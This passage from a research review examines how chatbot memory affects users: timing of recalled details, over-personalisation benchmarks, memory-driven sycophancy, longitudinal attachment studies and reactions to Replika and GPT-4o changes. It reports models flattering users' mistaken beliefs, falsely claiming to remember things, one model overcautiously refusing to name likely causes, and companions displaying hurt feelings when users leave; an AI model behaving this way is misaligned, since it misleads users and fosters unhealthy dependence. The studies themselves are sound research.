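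People who thought of the chatbot as a conversation partner tended to like paraphrases because they sounded more like a friend. Those who thought of it as a tool trusted their own words more than the chatbot's paraphrases. One participant liked seeing the exact wording of a plan to floss more because it felt like a commitment. Designers might therefore have the chatbot quote users' goals back to them and paraphrase in ordinary conversation.

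The two experiments had different results on whether memory makes people want to continue chatting. The promise of companionship increased that wish in one experiment, among people who began with easy questions, while specific references to flossing did not increase it in the other. A promised relationship may draw people back more than evidence of recall does. But the experiments also differed in topic, participants and chatbot, and three short chats about dental care may have given people little reason to continue.

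### Choosing the moment

A chatbot can also remember a fact correctly, phrase it well and still bring it up at the wrong time. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who used AI companions and similar chatbots, including Xingye, Doubao and Character.AI. Six took part in exploratory interviews, and eight described specific occasions when a chatbot had remembered something, forgotten it or raised it unprompted.

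One user who had been in a low mood received a message asking "are you okay?" two days later, while happily singing karaoke. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things, because of an old preference. In a role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death fight to comfort the user about a recorded fear of thunder. "He cannot tell which memories fit which moment," this user said. Others complained of companions that treated them as introverted in every situation, or mentioned a character's green watch so often that it lost its charm.

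The same people were annoyed when a chatbot failed to use what they had told it. The references they liked best tended to continue something from earlier without the chatbot saying it remembered. One person praised a companion for asking whether the latest batch of jasmine had dried. Another described a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. That gesture made the relationship feel continuous, but a survey that counts how often a chatbot says "I remember" would miss it.

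The researchers turned these accounts into a set of instructions for language models, which they call Reconsider. Suppose a user's sister has come home from hospital, and the user asks for ideas for a family dinner. Before using its note about the operation, the model should check:

- whether the note is still true and is about the right person;
- whether the user has allowed this use of it;
- whether it would improve the reply;
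- whether there is a reason to use it now;
- whether the note supports the conclusion (a week of worry does not make someone an anxious person).

The model can ignore the note, let it influence the menu without mentioning it, mention it openly, or ask permission without revealing its content. This choice matters more when the note concerns a mental health crisis.

To test the procedure, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios and had five language models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief instructions. Two other language models compared the 400 pairs of answers without being told which was which. One rated the Reconsider answer better in 36.5 per cent of pairs and the brief-instructions answer better in 21.3 per cent, with the rest tied. For the other, the figures were 50.8 per cent and 28.0 per cent. The advantage was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini, and uncertain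 for GPT and Claude.

In one scenario, a user had finished an exam and wanted to celebrate. With brief instructions, DeepSeek brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting that the user put them aside. With the Reconsider procedure, it mentioned only some recent tension and suggested a good meal or a film. But the procedure could also make a model too cautious. In another scenario, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the stored history contained two likely causes. Grok refused to guess and mentioned neither. Both judges preferred the answer that named them.

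These results are weaker evidence than the interviews. The judges often disagreed, and no human user rated the replies. The researchers also based both the scenarios and the procedure on the same interviews, which may have favoured the procedure. In a follow-up with DeepSeek and Claude, they compared Reconsider with a version that kept its general advice on conversation but dropped the rules about memory. Reconsider's net lead was 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other, compared with 20 or more for the same two models in the main test. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the general advice.

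### Memories that do not belong in the answer

The complaints in those interviews match a fault that Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call over-personalisation in *OP-Bench*. They divide it into irrelevance (bringing personal details into an unrelated answer), repetition (giving much the same answer to different questions) and sycophancy (putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy). Their benchmark has 1,700 test questions based on the long dialogue histories of 20 people. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer would not mention cooking.

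The researchers tested six language models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with plain retrieval of stored text and 40.5 with MemU, a system that organises memories for AI companions. Plain retrieval generally lowered scores less than the systems that summarise a user or build a profile of them. All the memory systems tended to return stored entries even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length.

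Adding memory also made the chatbot more likely to claim false memories. Some questions asked whether it remembered something the user had never told it, such as a period of study in Germany. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these suggestions fell from 68.5 without memory to between 22.2 and 26.8 with it. Users may well take a confident "yes, I remember" as proof that the chatbot was paying attention, so this fault could make it seem to remember more even though its memory has become less reliable.

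The size of these drops is weak evidence about everyday use. A model without memory cannot mention a user's cooking, so it automatically gets nearly full marks on irrelevance. Human reviewers also kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the answer without it. The benchmark therefore shows how different systems handle cases where memory tends to do harm.

Models vary widely in how often irrelevant memories affect their answers. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of memories and a question from another part of the user's life. Irrelevant memories affected GPT-5.2's answers in 4 per cent of cases, and those of a version of Qwen3 in 91 per cent. Avoiding irrelevant memories can mean underusing helpful ones, as GPT-5.2 did on 23 per cent of a separate set of questions. But a model can be fairly good at both. Claude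 Opus 4.5 underused helpful memories on only 2 per cent of those questions, and irrelevant memories affected its answers in 18 per cent of cases.

Filtering memories before the model sees them has been less successful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, this stopped irrelevant memories from intruding, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent, leaving the chatbot in effect without memory. Hu and colleagues tested five gentler methods and found a milder version of the same trade-off.

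### Stored profiles and flattery

Memory could increase dependence by making a chatbot more sycophantic. If a user finds the chatbot's agreement more pleasant than her friends' honest opinions, she may turn to it more often and to them less.

The best test of the first step used real conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five language models either a student's whole conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and forum users had decided in all ten cases that the person had. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic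 if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. They used a language model to classify the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with whole history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
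| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a summary of the user produced far more sycophancy than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the summary, may have mattered more than the information about the user. The length of the context also had some effect. When they filled the context window with conversations that contained nothing about the student, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Length alone could therefore account for most of Gemini's increase with the whole history.

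The researchers also tested whether Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini slanted their explanations of political topics towards each student's views. Having the history made no difference on average. The explanations moved closer to the student's opinions only when the model could infer those opinions accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Flattery did not depend on knowledge of the user in this way.

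In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) explain more specifically why condensed memory can do worse than a full history. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and later asks a question where that belief would be misleading. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one in 5.7 per cent of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 41.2 per cent when it used Mem0, a commercial system that extracts short notes. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. On science and medicine, the rates were much lower, at 1.1 per cent with the whole conversation and between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent with the memory systems.

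The researchers attribute the sycophancy to what the notes leave out. Mem0 cut each moral conversation to about 47 tokens, which tended to keep the user's opinion and omit the assistant's objection. Making the assistant more critical hardly changed sycophancy with Mem0 (43.7 per cent with a supportive assistant, 42.1 per cent with a critical one). It fell to 6.9 per cent when the user accepted the criticism, because the user's own words then included the correction. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the history as a whole, also reduced sycophancy, so summary memory need not be sycophantic if it records the disagreement.

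Some of this behaviour is better described as reliance on the notes than as flattery. When the user's stored belief was correct and the model had been wrong, the memory systems led it to the right answer in 72 to 87 per cent of the moral cases. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, similarly found that a model can treat a single remembered remark as evidence on a question of fact. When they placed a familiar but mistaken memory before such questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent.

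*PersistBench* reports by far the highest figures. The median model failed on about 97 per cent of its sycophancy questions, and GPT-5.2, the best model, failed on 59 per cent. But Pulipaka and colleagues found these questions by automatically searching for combinations of memories and queries that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. When they turned memory off, failures fell substantially but did not disappear, and this fall is better evidence that memory has an effect than the 97 per cent figure.

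### From flattery to dependence

These tests show that stored information about a user can make a language model more agreeable. The effect depends on the model and on how the system condenses and presents the information. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in the students' data. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is less clear. Jain and colleagues had to build their own profiles because companies do not make their chatbots' memory features available to outside programs, and those features may behave differently.

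None of these studies showed that the added flattery makes users dependent. The students did not receive the flattering advice as part of a continuing relationship with the chatbot, and the researchers did not study how such advice might affect a person's mood, self-image or behaviour. The only people involved in the other benchmarks were those who checked the questions or answers. There is a little evidence about trust, which can lead to reliance. Jain and colleagues cite work by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased users' trust in a chatbot when its manner was less friendly. But people can also trust a source of information without becoming dependent on it.

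Flattery might drive some users away. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed objected when a companion chatbot inferred, from how often its user confided in it, that the user wanted a listener more than guidance. For people like this interviewee, memory that makes a chatbot more accommodating could weaken the bond.

An experiment could settle whether memory increases dependence through flattery by varying memory and agreement separately. Researchers would give some users a chatbot with memory and others one without. Within each group, they would train half the chatbots to disagree when the user is wrong, while keeping all of them equally warm. After several weeks they would measure dependence, for example by asking about failed attempts to cut back. If memory increased dependence only among users whose chatbot wasn't trained to disagree, it would be acting through flattery. If the increase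 was the same regardless of that training, memory would be acting in some other way, perhaps through the feeling of being known or a reluctance to leave a long history behind.

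## Studies that follow users over time and ask them about memory

People who use a chatbot every day for months build up a history with it that a short experiment cannot reproduce. Researchers have studied this by following users for days or weeks, interviewing them, and reading what they post online. These studies are closer to ordinary use than most experiments, but none of those below compared the same chatbot with and without memory. They can show that people who feel remembered by a chatbot also tend to feel close to it or disclose more, and sometimes which came first, but something other than memory could be the cause.

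### Ten days with a voice agent

The students who talked to the voice agent InteLLA for five minutes a day rated ten statements from 1 to 7 after every session. Sumida and colleagues combined the answers into five ratings: familiarity, comfort with disclosure, perceived memory, conversation quality and enjoyment. They also interviewed 18 of the 24 students at the end.

Ratings from a single session say little about cause, because a student who enjoyed Tuesday's conversation may rate everything about it highly. The researchers therefore used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether one rating today predicts a different rating in the next session. For perceived memory and disclosure, it looks like this:

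comfort next time = student's own baseline + ρ × comfort today + β × perceived memory today + overall trend

The model compares each student with her own baseline, so someone who rates everything highly does not create a false link. The ρ term accounts for the fact that a student who is comfortable today will probably be comfortable tomorrow. If β is still above zero, students who feel more remembered than usual today are more comfortable next time than their comfort today would suggest. Swapping the two ratings tests whether comfort predicts feeling remembered later. The researchers tested all 20 possible paths between the five ratings, and five paths were statistically significant.

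| Rating today | Rating in the next session | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived memory | Comfort with disclosure | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Enjoyment | Perceived memory | 0.343 | below 0.001 |
| Familiarity | Perceived memory | 0.290 | 0.005 |
| Comfort with disclosure | Perceived memory | 0.268 | 0.033 |
| Enjoyment | Comfort with disclosure | 0.280 | 0.022 |

Feeling remembered predicted more comfort with disclosure the next day, but this path was weaker than all three paths leading to perceived memory. Students who had fun one day felt more remembered the next, perhaps because they were readier to notice a memory reference or to give InteLLA credit for it. They may also have told InteLLA more on the first day, which gave it more to bring up. With 20 tests, chance alone would produce about one result at p < 0.05, and only the first two paths in the table would remain significant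 after a strict correction for multiple tests.

The researchers then tested whether perceived memory led to later enjoyment through disclosure. They multiplied the path from memory to next-session comfort (0.165) by the link between comfort and enjoyment (0.497) to get an indirect effect of 0.082 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.029 to 0.155). When they added conversation quality as a second possible route, the interval for the disclosure route stayed above zero (0.011 to 0.089). The remaining direct link between memory and later enjoyment was close to zero (0.005).

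This result doesn't establish that comfort made the conversations more enjoyable, because students rated both in the same questionnaire after the same session. Enjoying the conversation may instead have made them comfortable. The "disclosure" rating also measures how comfortable students felt about sharing, not what they told InteLLA. In the cross-lagged model, perceived memory did not significantly predict enjoyment in the next session (0.069).

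Only one of the two statements in the memory rating is about remembering past conversations. The other is "I feel that this conversational AI understands me", and a warm manner could lead students to agree with it even if the AI remembered nothing. An index of overlap, which approaches 1 when two scales measure the same thing, was 0.98 for perceived memory and conversation quality. It fell to 0.75 for changes between sessions, so the two are not identical. The students also had to rate InteLLA's memory of past conversations after the first session, when there were none.

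The average rating of perceived memory did not rise over the ten sessions, even though InteLLA could draw on nine earlier conversations by the last one. Comfort with disclosure rose by 0.081 points a session, or about 0.7 points in all. Ten days of practice with a version of InteLLA without memory might have produced the same rise, but the study had no such group for comparison. Sumida and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version of their statistical model, which would separate lasting differences between people from daily changes, needs many more than 24 participants.

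The interviews make it more plausible that memory has an effect. One student said that being called by name made a session feel like "an extension of yesterday's conversation". Another said that after InteLLA forgot her cat's name and repeated its questions, she stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. Most lapses probably mattered less. The researchers counted 24 sharp drops in perceived memory from one session to the next, and after 16 of them the rating returned to its earlier level.

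### A month with a new chatbot

Students who volunteer for daily English conversation may respond differently from companion users. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI, then invited some of them to chat once a week with a new chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth. The chatbot had no invented personality and was instructed to be an AI companion that listens and keeps its replies short. From the second week, it received the text of each person's earlier chats, a small version of full-history memory.

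Participants rated the new chatbot on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companion. The table shows how much lower they rated the new chatbot.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| How irreplaceable it felt | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress at losing access | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

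Attachment to the chatbot fell further behind in the second week, the first in which it had anything to remember. If being remembered strengthened attachment quickly, the gap should have narrowed that week. However, the chatbot's novelty was probably wearing off at the same time, which could have hidden any benefit from memory.

By the third week, the difference in attachment was no longer statistically significant. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that companionship can develop quickly, even with a generic chatbot. But a non-significant difference does not show that the two bonds were equal. People who disliked the new chatbot may also have been more likely to drop out, which would raise the later averages.

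The other two gaps stayed large and significant throughout. Attachment theory and the investment model would both predict this, because participants had more than a month of stored history with their own companion and only four chats with the new one. They had also chosen their own companion, and many had given it a personality they liked, so stored history is only one possible reason their own companion felt harder to replace.

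People's ratings of their own companion also predicted how they rated the new chatbot, beginning in the first week. Some people seem to form strong impressions of almost any chatbot they talk to. This matters when interpreting one-off surveys, including the one that began this study. In that survey, memory was one of seven capacities that made up a rating of agency, the chatbot's perceived ability to think, plan and act. Users who rated their companion higher on agency reported a stronger parasocial bond, engaged with it more and were more attached to it. But the researchers tested 840 chains of this kind, and all were significant except some that ran through a measure of how positive people's disclosures were. General fondness for the companion is a likely reason that nearly every rating predicted every other. Fond users may credit their companion with a better memory, much as the students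 who had enjoyed InteLLA felt more remembered the next day.

### What users say about being remembered and forgotten

Users' own accounts help show what people mean when they say a chatbot remembers them, though they can't measure how much memory matters. One companion user told Guo and colleagues that when a character recalled something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." Another felt as though a character had lived through their stories too. For these users, being remembered seems to have meant feeling that someone had shared their past, not just that someone could recite it.

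A chatbot with outdated memories could leave a user feeling less understood than one with no memory would. In one role-play, the user's character had improved at school over about two years of story time, but the chatbot went back to treating the character as a poor student. Another user complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." An outdated profile entry could easily cause this kind of mistake.

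*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes Replika users who had to remind the app of their hobbies, their preferences and sometimes their names. Some did not seem to mind, and one compared it to being friends with Dory, the forgetful fish in *Finding Nemo*. Users who were trying to grow closer to their Replika found the forgetting more disheartening. When the conversation broke down, some blamed themselves for not trying hard enough.

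Some users evidently stay attached to a chatbot that has a poor memory. But users who gave up on Replika after it forgot their name are less likely to appear in research on its users, so these accounts probably understate how many people leave because the chatbot forgets things.

A bond can also last longer than any one app's memory. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues had been attached to the same original character for six or seven years, since before Character.AI existed, and had used several chatbots to play him. The user's own imagination and memory must have supplied much of the continuity. Parasocial theory predicts this kind of bond, which depends on the viewer's memory.

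General-purpose assistants raise a different problem, because users may not know what the system has stored. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who thought memory helped build a relationship with ChatGPT, as it does with people. They also saw its memory as machine-like: detailed, accurate, permanent and without emotion. Yet most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them. Their feelings about memory in general were a poor guide to how they felt about what ChatGPT had stored. Researchers who ask only whether people like being remembered would miss this difference.

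Users also disagree about what a chatbot should remember. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people built their own support chatbots and noticed that the bots did not consistently remember earlier conversations. Several wanted to remove certain conversations. Another wanted to keep the unhappy ones, because real relationships include bad times too. Someone else suggested a setting that would block a memory for a while and restore it later, since the same memory might be unwelcome in one mood and helpful in another. One person Guo and colleagues spoke to thought that if a chatbot had to remember a passing mood, a week was long enough. If these preferences are common, storing more could please some users and upset others, and a study that reports only the average might find no effect.

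### The work of keeping a shared past

Some users try to supply the memory that a companion chatbot lacks. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, using a language model to pick out posts that teenagers had probably written. Nobody verified the posters' ages, and the researchers published paraphrases to protect their identities. One poster kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, but it forgot them again. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. A third could not bear waiting for access to return and used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the platform.

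Some of this work preserves the companion's manner rather than its knowledge of the past. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes a technique for ChatGPT. The user asks the companion to describe its style in detail, saves the description, and pastes it into ChatGPT's standing instructions whenever the companion's voice starts to drift. Users also tell the companion directly when it has drifted. One poster in the study of teenagers likewise wanted a character back with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

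When users say that a companion is or isn't "the same", they may be talking about its memory, its voice or both. One can change without the other. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion users in China, found that even a complete archive might not restore a companion that seemed to remember having been there. An experiment to isolate the effect of memory would have to keep the voice constant.

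The investment model suggests that the work of making up for a companion's poor memory could make the companion harder to leave. A user who writes a biography for her companion and pastes it into every new chat has put in more effort than one whose app remembers automatically. Poor memory might therefore increase commitment among the users who put up with it. Better automatic memory would remove some of the effort while adding a stored history to lose. But people probably do this work because they are already attached, and forum posts cannot show whether the effort strengthens the attachment further.

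### Why some find it hard to leave

Namvarpour and colleagues call the shared past "relational continuity". They argue that it makes the companion recognisable from one session to the next, and so makes interruptions more painful. They infer this mainly from how users reacted when continuity failed. The posts about leaving also suggest other causes.

One user said that a character acted upset whenever it heard that the user would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it was not real. Displays of hurt feelings are relationship-seeking behaviour, which a companion without stored memory could also produce. A third user became attached and kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. This user may have partly feared losing the stored history, but did not say so in the post.

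Other posts fit the definition of dependence more closely. One person used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over studying for upcoming exams. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher was speaking. A person can recognise these harms and still be unable to stop, but the accounts don't show that a chatbot with less memory would have been easier to stop using.

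The researchers' search method also makes such cases look more common than they are, because it gave extra weight to posts that mentioned attachment together with distress, or overuse together with recovery. Teenagers who used a companion for a month and lost interest had little reason to post, and the search would probably have missed their posts if they had. The collection shows what problems with companions can look like, but not how often they happen or whether memory makes them more likely.

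Users also have their own memories of their past with a chatbot, and deleting the chatbot's memory would not erase these. A poster in this study sometimes had trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

### Disclosure and well-being

If feeling remembered leads people to disclose more, it matters whether this is good for them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. They measured well-being with six questions on topics including life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, and disclosure by asking how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots.

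Leaving out age, gender and other background factors, their model of well-being was:

difference in well-being = −0.28 C + 0.08 D − 0.38 (C × D)

Among people with average willingness to disclose, those who mainly used chatbots for companionship scored 0.28 lower on well-being than other users. The gap was 0.66 among people whose willingness to disclose was one standard deviation above average. Among those one standard deviation below average, companionship users scored 0.10 higher than other users. Among people who mainly used chatbots for other purposes, greater willingness to disclose was associated with slightly higher well-being.

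The interaction between companionship and disclosure depends on a small group, the 11.8 per cent of participants (about 133 people) who chose companionship as their main use. The researchers also classified people by how they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot, which made about half of them companionship users. With this measure, the interaction was much smaller (−0.11) and not statistically significant. The researchers could not test the interaction with the chat histories because the model did not produce a stable estimate.

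The direction of causation is also unclear. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the researchers suspect several causes, including that a chatbot cannot share personal information in return as a person would. If so, confiding in a companion would help less than confiding in a friend. But people who are already unhappy may have more to confide. In the donated chats, 60.8 per cent of the high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0 per cent suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they say they can't rule out this reverse explanation.

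PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that followed people over time and found initial evidence that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may later make them lonelier. The researchers called their analyses exploratory, and one analysis found no later fall in social connection among people who had increased their use. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026), which combined social media posts with 18 interviews, found that users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

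Zhang and colleagues did not measure memory, so their results are relevant to memory only if it increases disclosure. Even then, multiplying the effect of perceived memory on disclosure among InteLLA's students by the effect of disclosure on well-being among Character.AI's users would not give a valid estimate of memory's effect on well-being. The first effect describes how the same student changes from one day to the next, while the second comes from comparing different people at a single moment. Unhappy people may disclose more than happy ones even if disclosure has no effect on happiness.

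If disclosure to a companion lowers well-being, memory could do harm by encouraging disclosure, mainly among people who come to the chatbot for company. But if distress leads people to disclose, memory would draw the most private information from users who are already struggling, without necessarily making them feel worse. It might help some of them, since a chatbot that remembers what a user said about suicide can ask about it the next day.

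## What happens when products change, lose or delete memory

Companies often change chatbots that people are already attached to. They remove features, replace the underlying model, delete stored conversations or close the service. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment and compare what users write before and after it, which lets them study reactions they could not ethically provoke. But a company may change several things at once, so researchers studying memory have to separate the effects of losing stored history from those of a change in the chatbot's manner or the loss of access to it.

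### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with subscribers now replied "let's change the subject". Users kept their companions, but some said the personality had changed too, apparently even in the free version, which had never offered erotic role-play.

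De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika from January and February 2023. They used a language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60 a day. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13 to 0.65 per cent of posts), and the total that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

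The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the February change very probably caused it. They also read 100 of the posts that a classifier had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. However, the number of daily posts had quadrupled, and many of the people posting in February may not have posted in January. The figures therefore describe how the forum changed, which may differ from how the average user felt.

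A newer study by De Freitas and his co-authors, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compares the Replika change with ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026), reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20 per cent of the Replika posts and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on the language of the posts, not on clinical assessments of the writers.

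The Replika half of this study covers the same event as the earlier study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. The daily averages in the earlier paper also imply a smaller shift, with negative posts rising from about 25 to 38 per cent, roughly half the increase in the newer study. The choice of posts and the method of classifying them evidently affect the results a lot.

### Is it still the same companion?

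De Freitas and his co-authors attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They tested this idea by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that their app had just been updated. Half read that the companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, but otherwise thought and acted as before. The others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original companion.

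| Imagined update | Mourning without an option to return | Mourning with an option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

A companion's colder manner was enough to make people expect to mourn, although the scenario mentioned no loss of memory. The option to return reduced expected mourning by about 12 points on a scale that ran up to 100. But it increased expected mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

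In a second experiment, with 302 users, even an improvement produced some mourning. Mourning averaged 13.9 points with no change, 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40.0 when its new abilities let it talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and be in love with over 600 of them.

Participants only imagined these updates, and people may react differently to real ones. The cold companion also rejected the user, so some of the mourning may have been about rejection more than a changed identity. De Freitas and colleagues found that the sense of a lost identity statistically accounted for much of the mourning. But participants rated both on the same page, and expecting to mourn could easily have led someone to agree that the original companion was gone.

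None of the experiments included a companion that lost its memory, but the researchers cite work on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. Changes in morality or personality affect these judgements more than changes in memory, even when people are judging a relative with a neurodegenerative disease. By this reasoning, a Replika that forgot its user but stayed affectionate would seem more like itself than one that remembered everything but became cold.

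The comparison with relatives may not hold for chatbots. A woman whose father has dementia still recognises his face and voice, and there is only one of him. Thousands of companions can run on the same model and behave in much the same way, so the stored history may be most of what distinguishes one user's companion from another's. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users see an update as a loss when it disrupts several of the features by which they recognise the companion, and as a new version when they can absorb the changes. If memory is one of these features, losing it might do little harm by itself but a great deal if the companion's voice also changes.

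### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and how OpenAI temporarily brought the old model back for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Because OpenAI stores saved facts and past chats separately from the model, changing the model did not itself erase them. The case therefore helps distinguish users' reactions to a change in a chatbot's manner from their reactions to a loss of memory.

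Some users believed that their companion could exist only on GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of a warmer model, while an English-speaking user complained that the new one reasoned badly and contradicted itself. A count of negative posts combines grief over losing a model with complaints about the new model's performance.

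OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* reports that these models communicate differently and that some people with AI companions were still mourning in February 2026. Users can also notice a change when the company has not announced one. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* studied, about 22 per cent of discussions about models concerned a companion whose personality drifted while the model version stayed the same.

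Even in this case, manner and memory are not completely separate. *PersistBench* showed that models differ widely in how often they use stored facts. A new model could bring up a user's past less often than the old one did, even with identical stored text, and the user would notice a poorer memory as well as a colder manner.

### Changes that came closer to memory alone

In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) describe an earlier crisis at Replika, in December 2020, when an update wiped the history users had built up with their companions, in some cases over years. They examined 14,081 posts and comments, mostly complaints about errors, from the Replika forum between 2017 and the end of 2020. The number of posts tripled in the weeks after the update, and users described their loss in terms that resembled bereavement.

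Vidler and Middleweek treat this as a natural experiment on lost history, but users also reported being unable to reconnect with their companion at all, and the measurements don't separate the two problems. Average sentiment fell to 0.102 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is still slightly positive and higher than the average for any of the four kinds of error in the study. Scoring individual words may work poorly here, because a grieving user who writes "I love him" gets a positive score.

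Ordinary forgetting also distressed users in this forum. Companions repeatedly asked about relatives who had died, or forgot a partner's name. The user still has the companion, and its manner may not have changed, but a question about a dead relative brings back a painful loss that the user has already told it about.

Chai, another companion app, ran a trial that limited visible chat history to the most recent 14 days. This is the closest example to a change in history alone. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Disrupted Companionship* that users objected because they returned to old conversations to reread them and pick up where they had left off. The researchers describe no change in the characters' manner, but they do not separately estimate the trial's effect on users' distress. Hiding old messages from the user is also different from removing them from what the model can read.

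The opposite test is to see what happens when a product adds memory. ChatGPT began referencing past chats in April 2025, but OpenAI also released an update that month that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. If users grew closer to ChatGPT that spring, better memory and greater flattery would both be plausible causes.

### When the whole companion goes

Soulmate, a companion app with thousands of users, closed in September 2023 after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed people affected by the closure. According to a summary by Do and colleagues, most of the 58 users in her analysis found the loss emotionally complex. They often described it as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

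Futurism describes two users who prepared differently for Soulmate's closure. One wanted to preserve something of his companion, so he asked it questions about itself and used the answers to build an imitation in another app, Kindroid. He gave the imitation a backstory in which the Soulmate offices had been destroyed. The other user asked her companion whether she should replicate it elsewhere, and it told her not to. She let it go and held a ritual to mourn it the day before the app closed.

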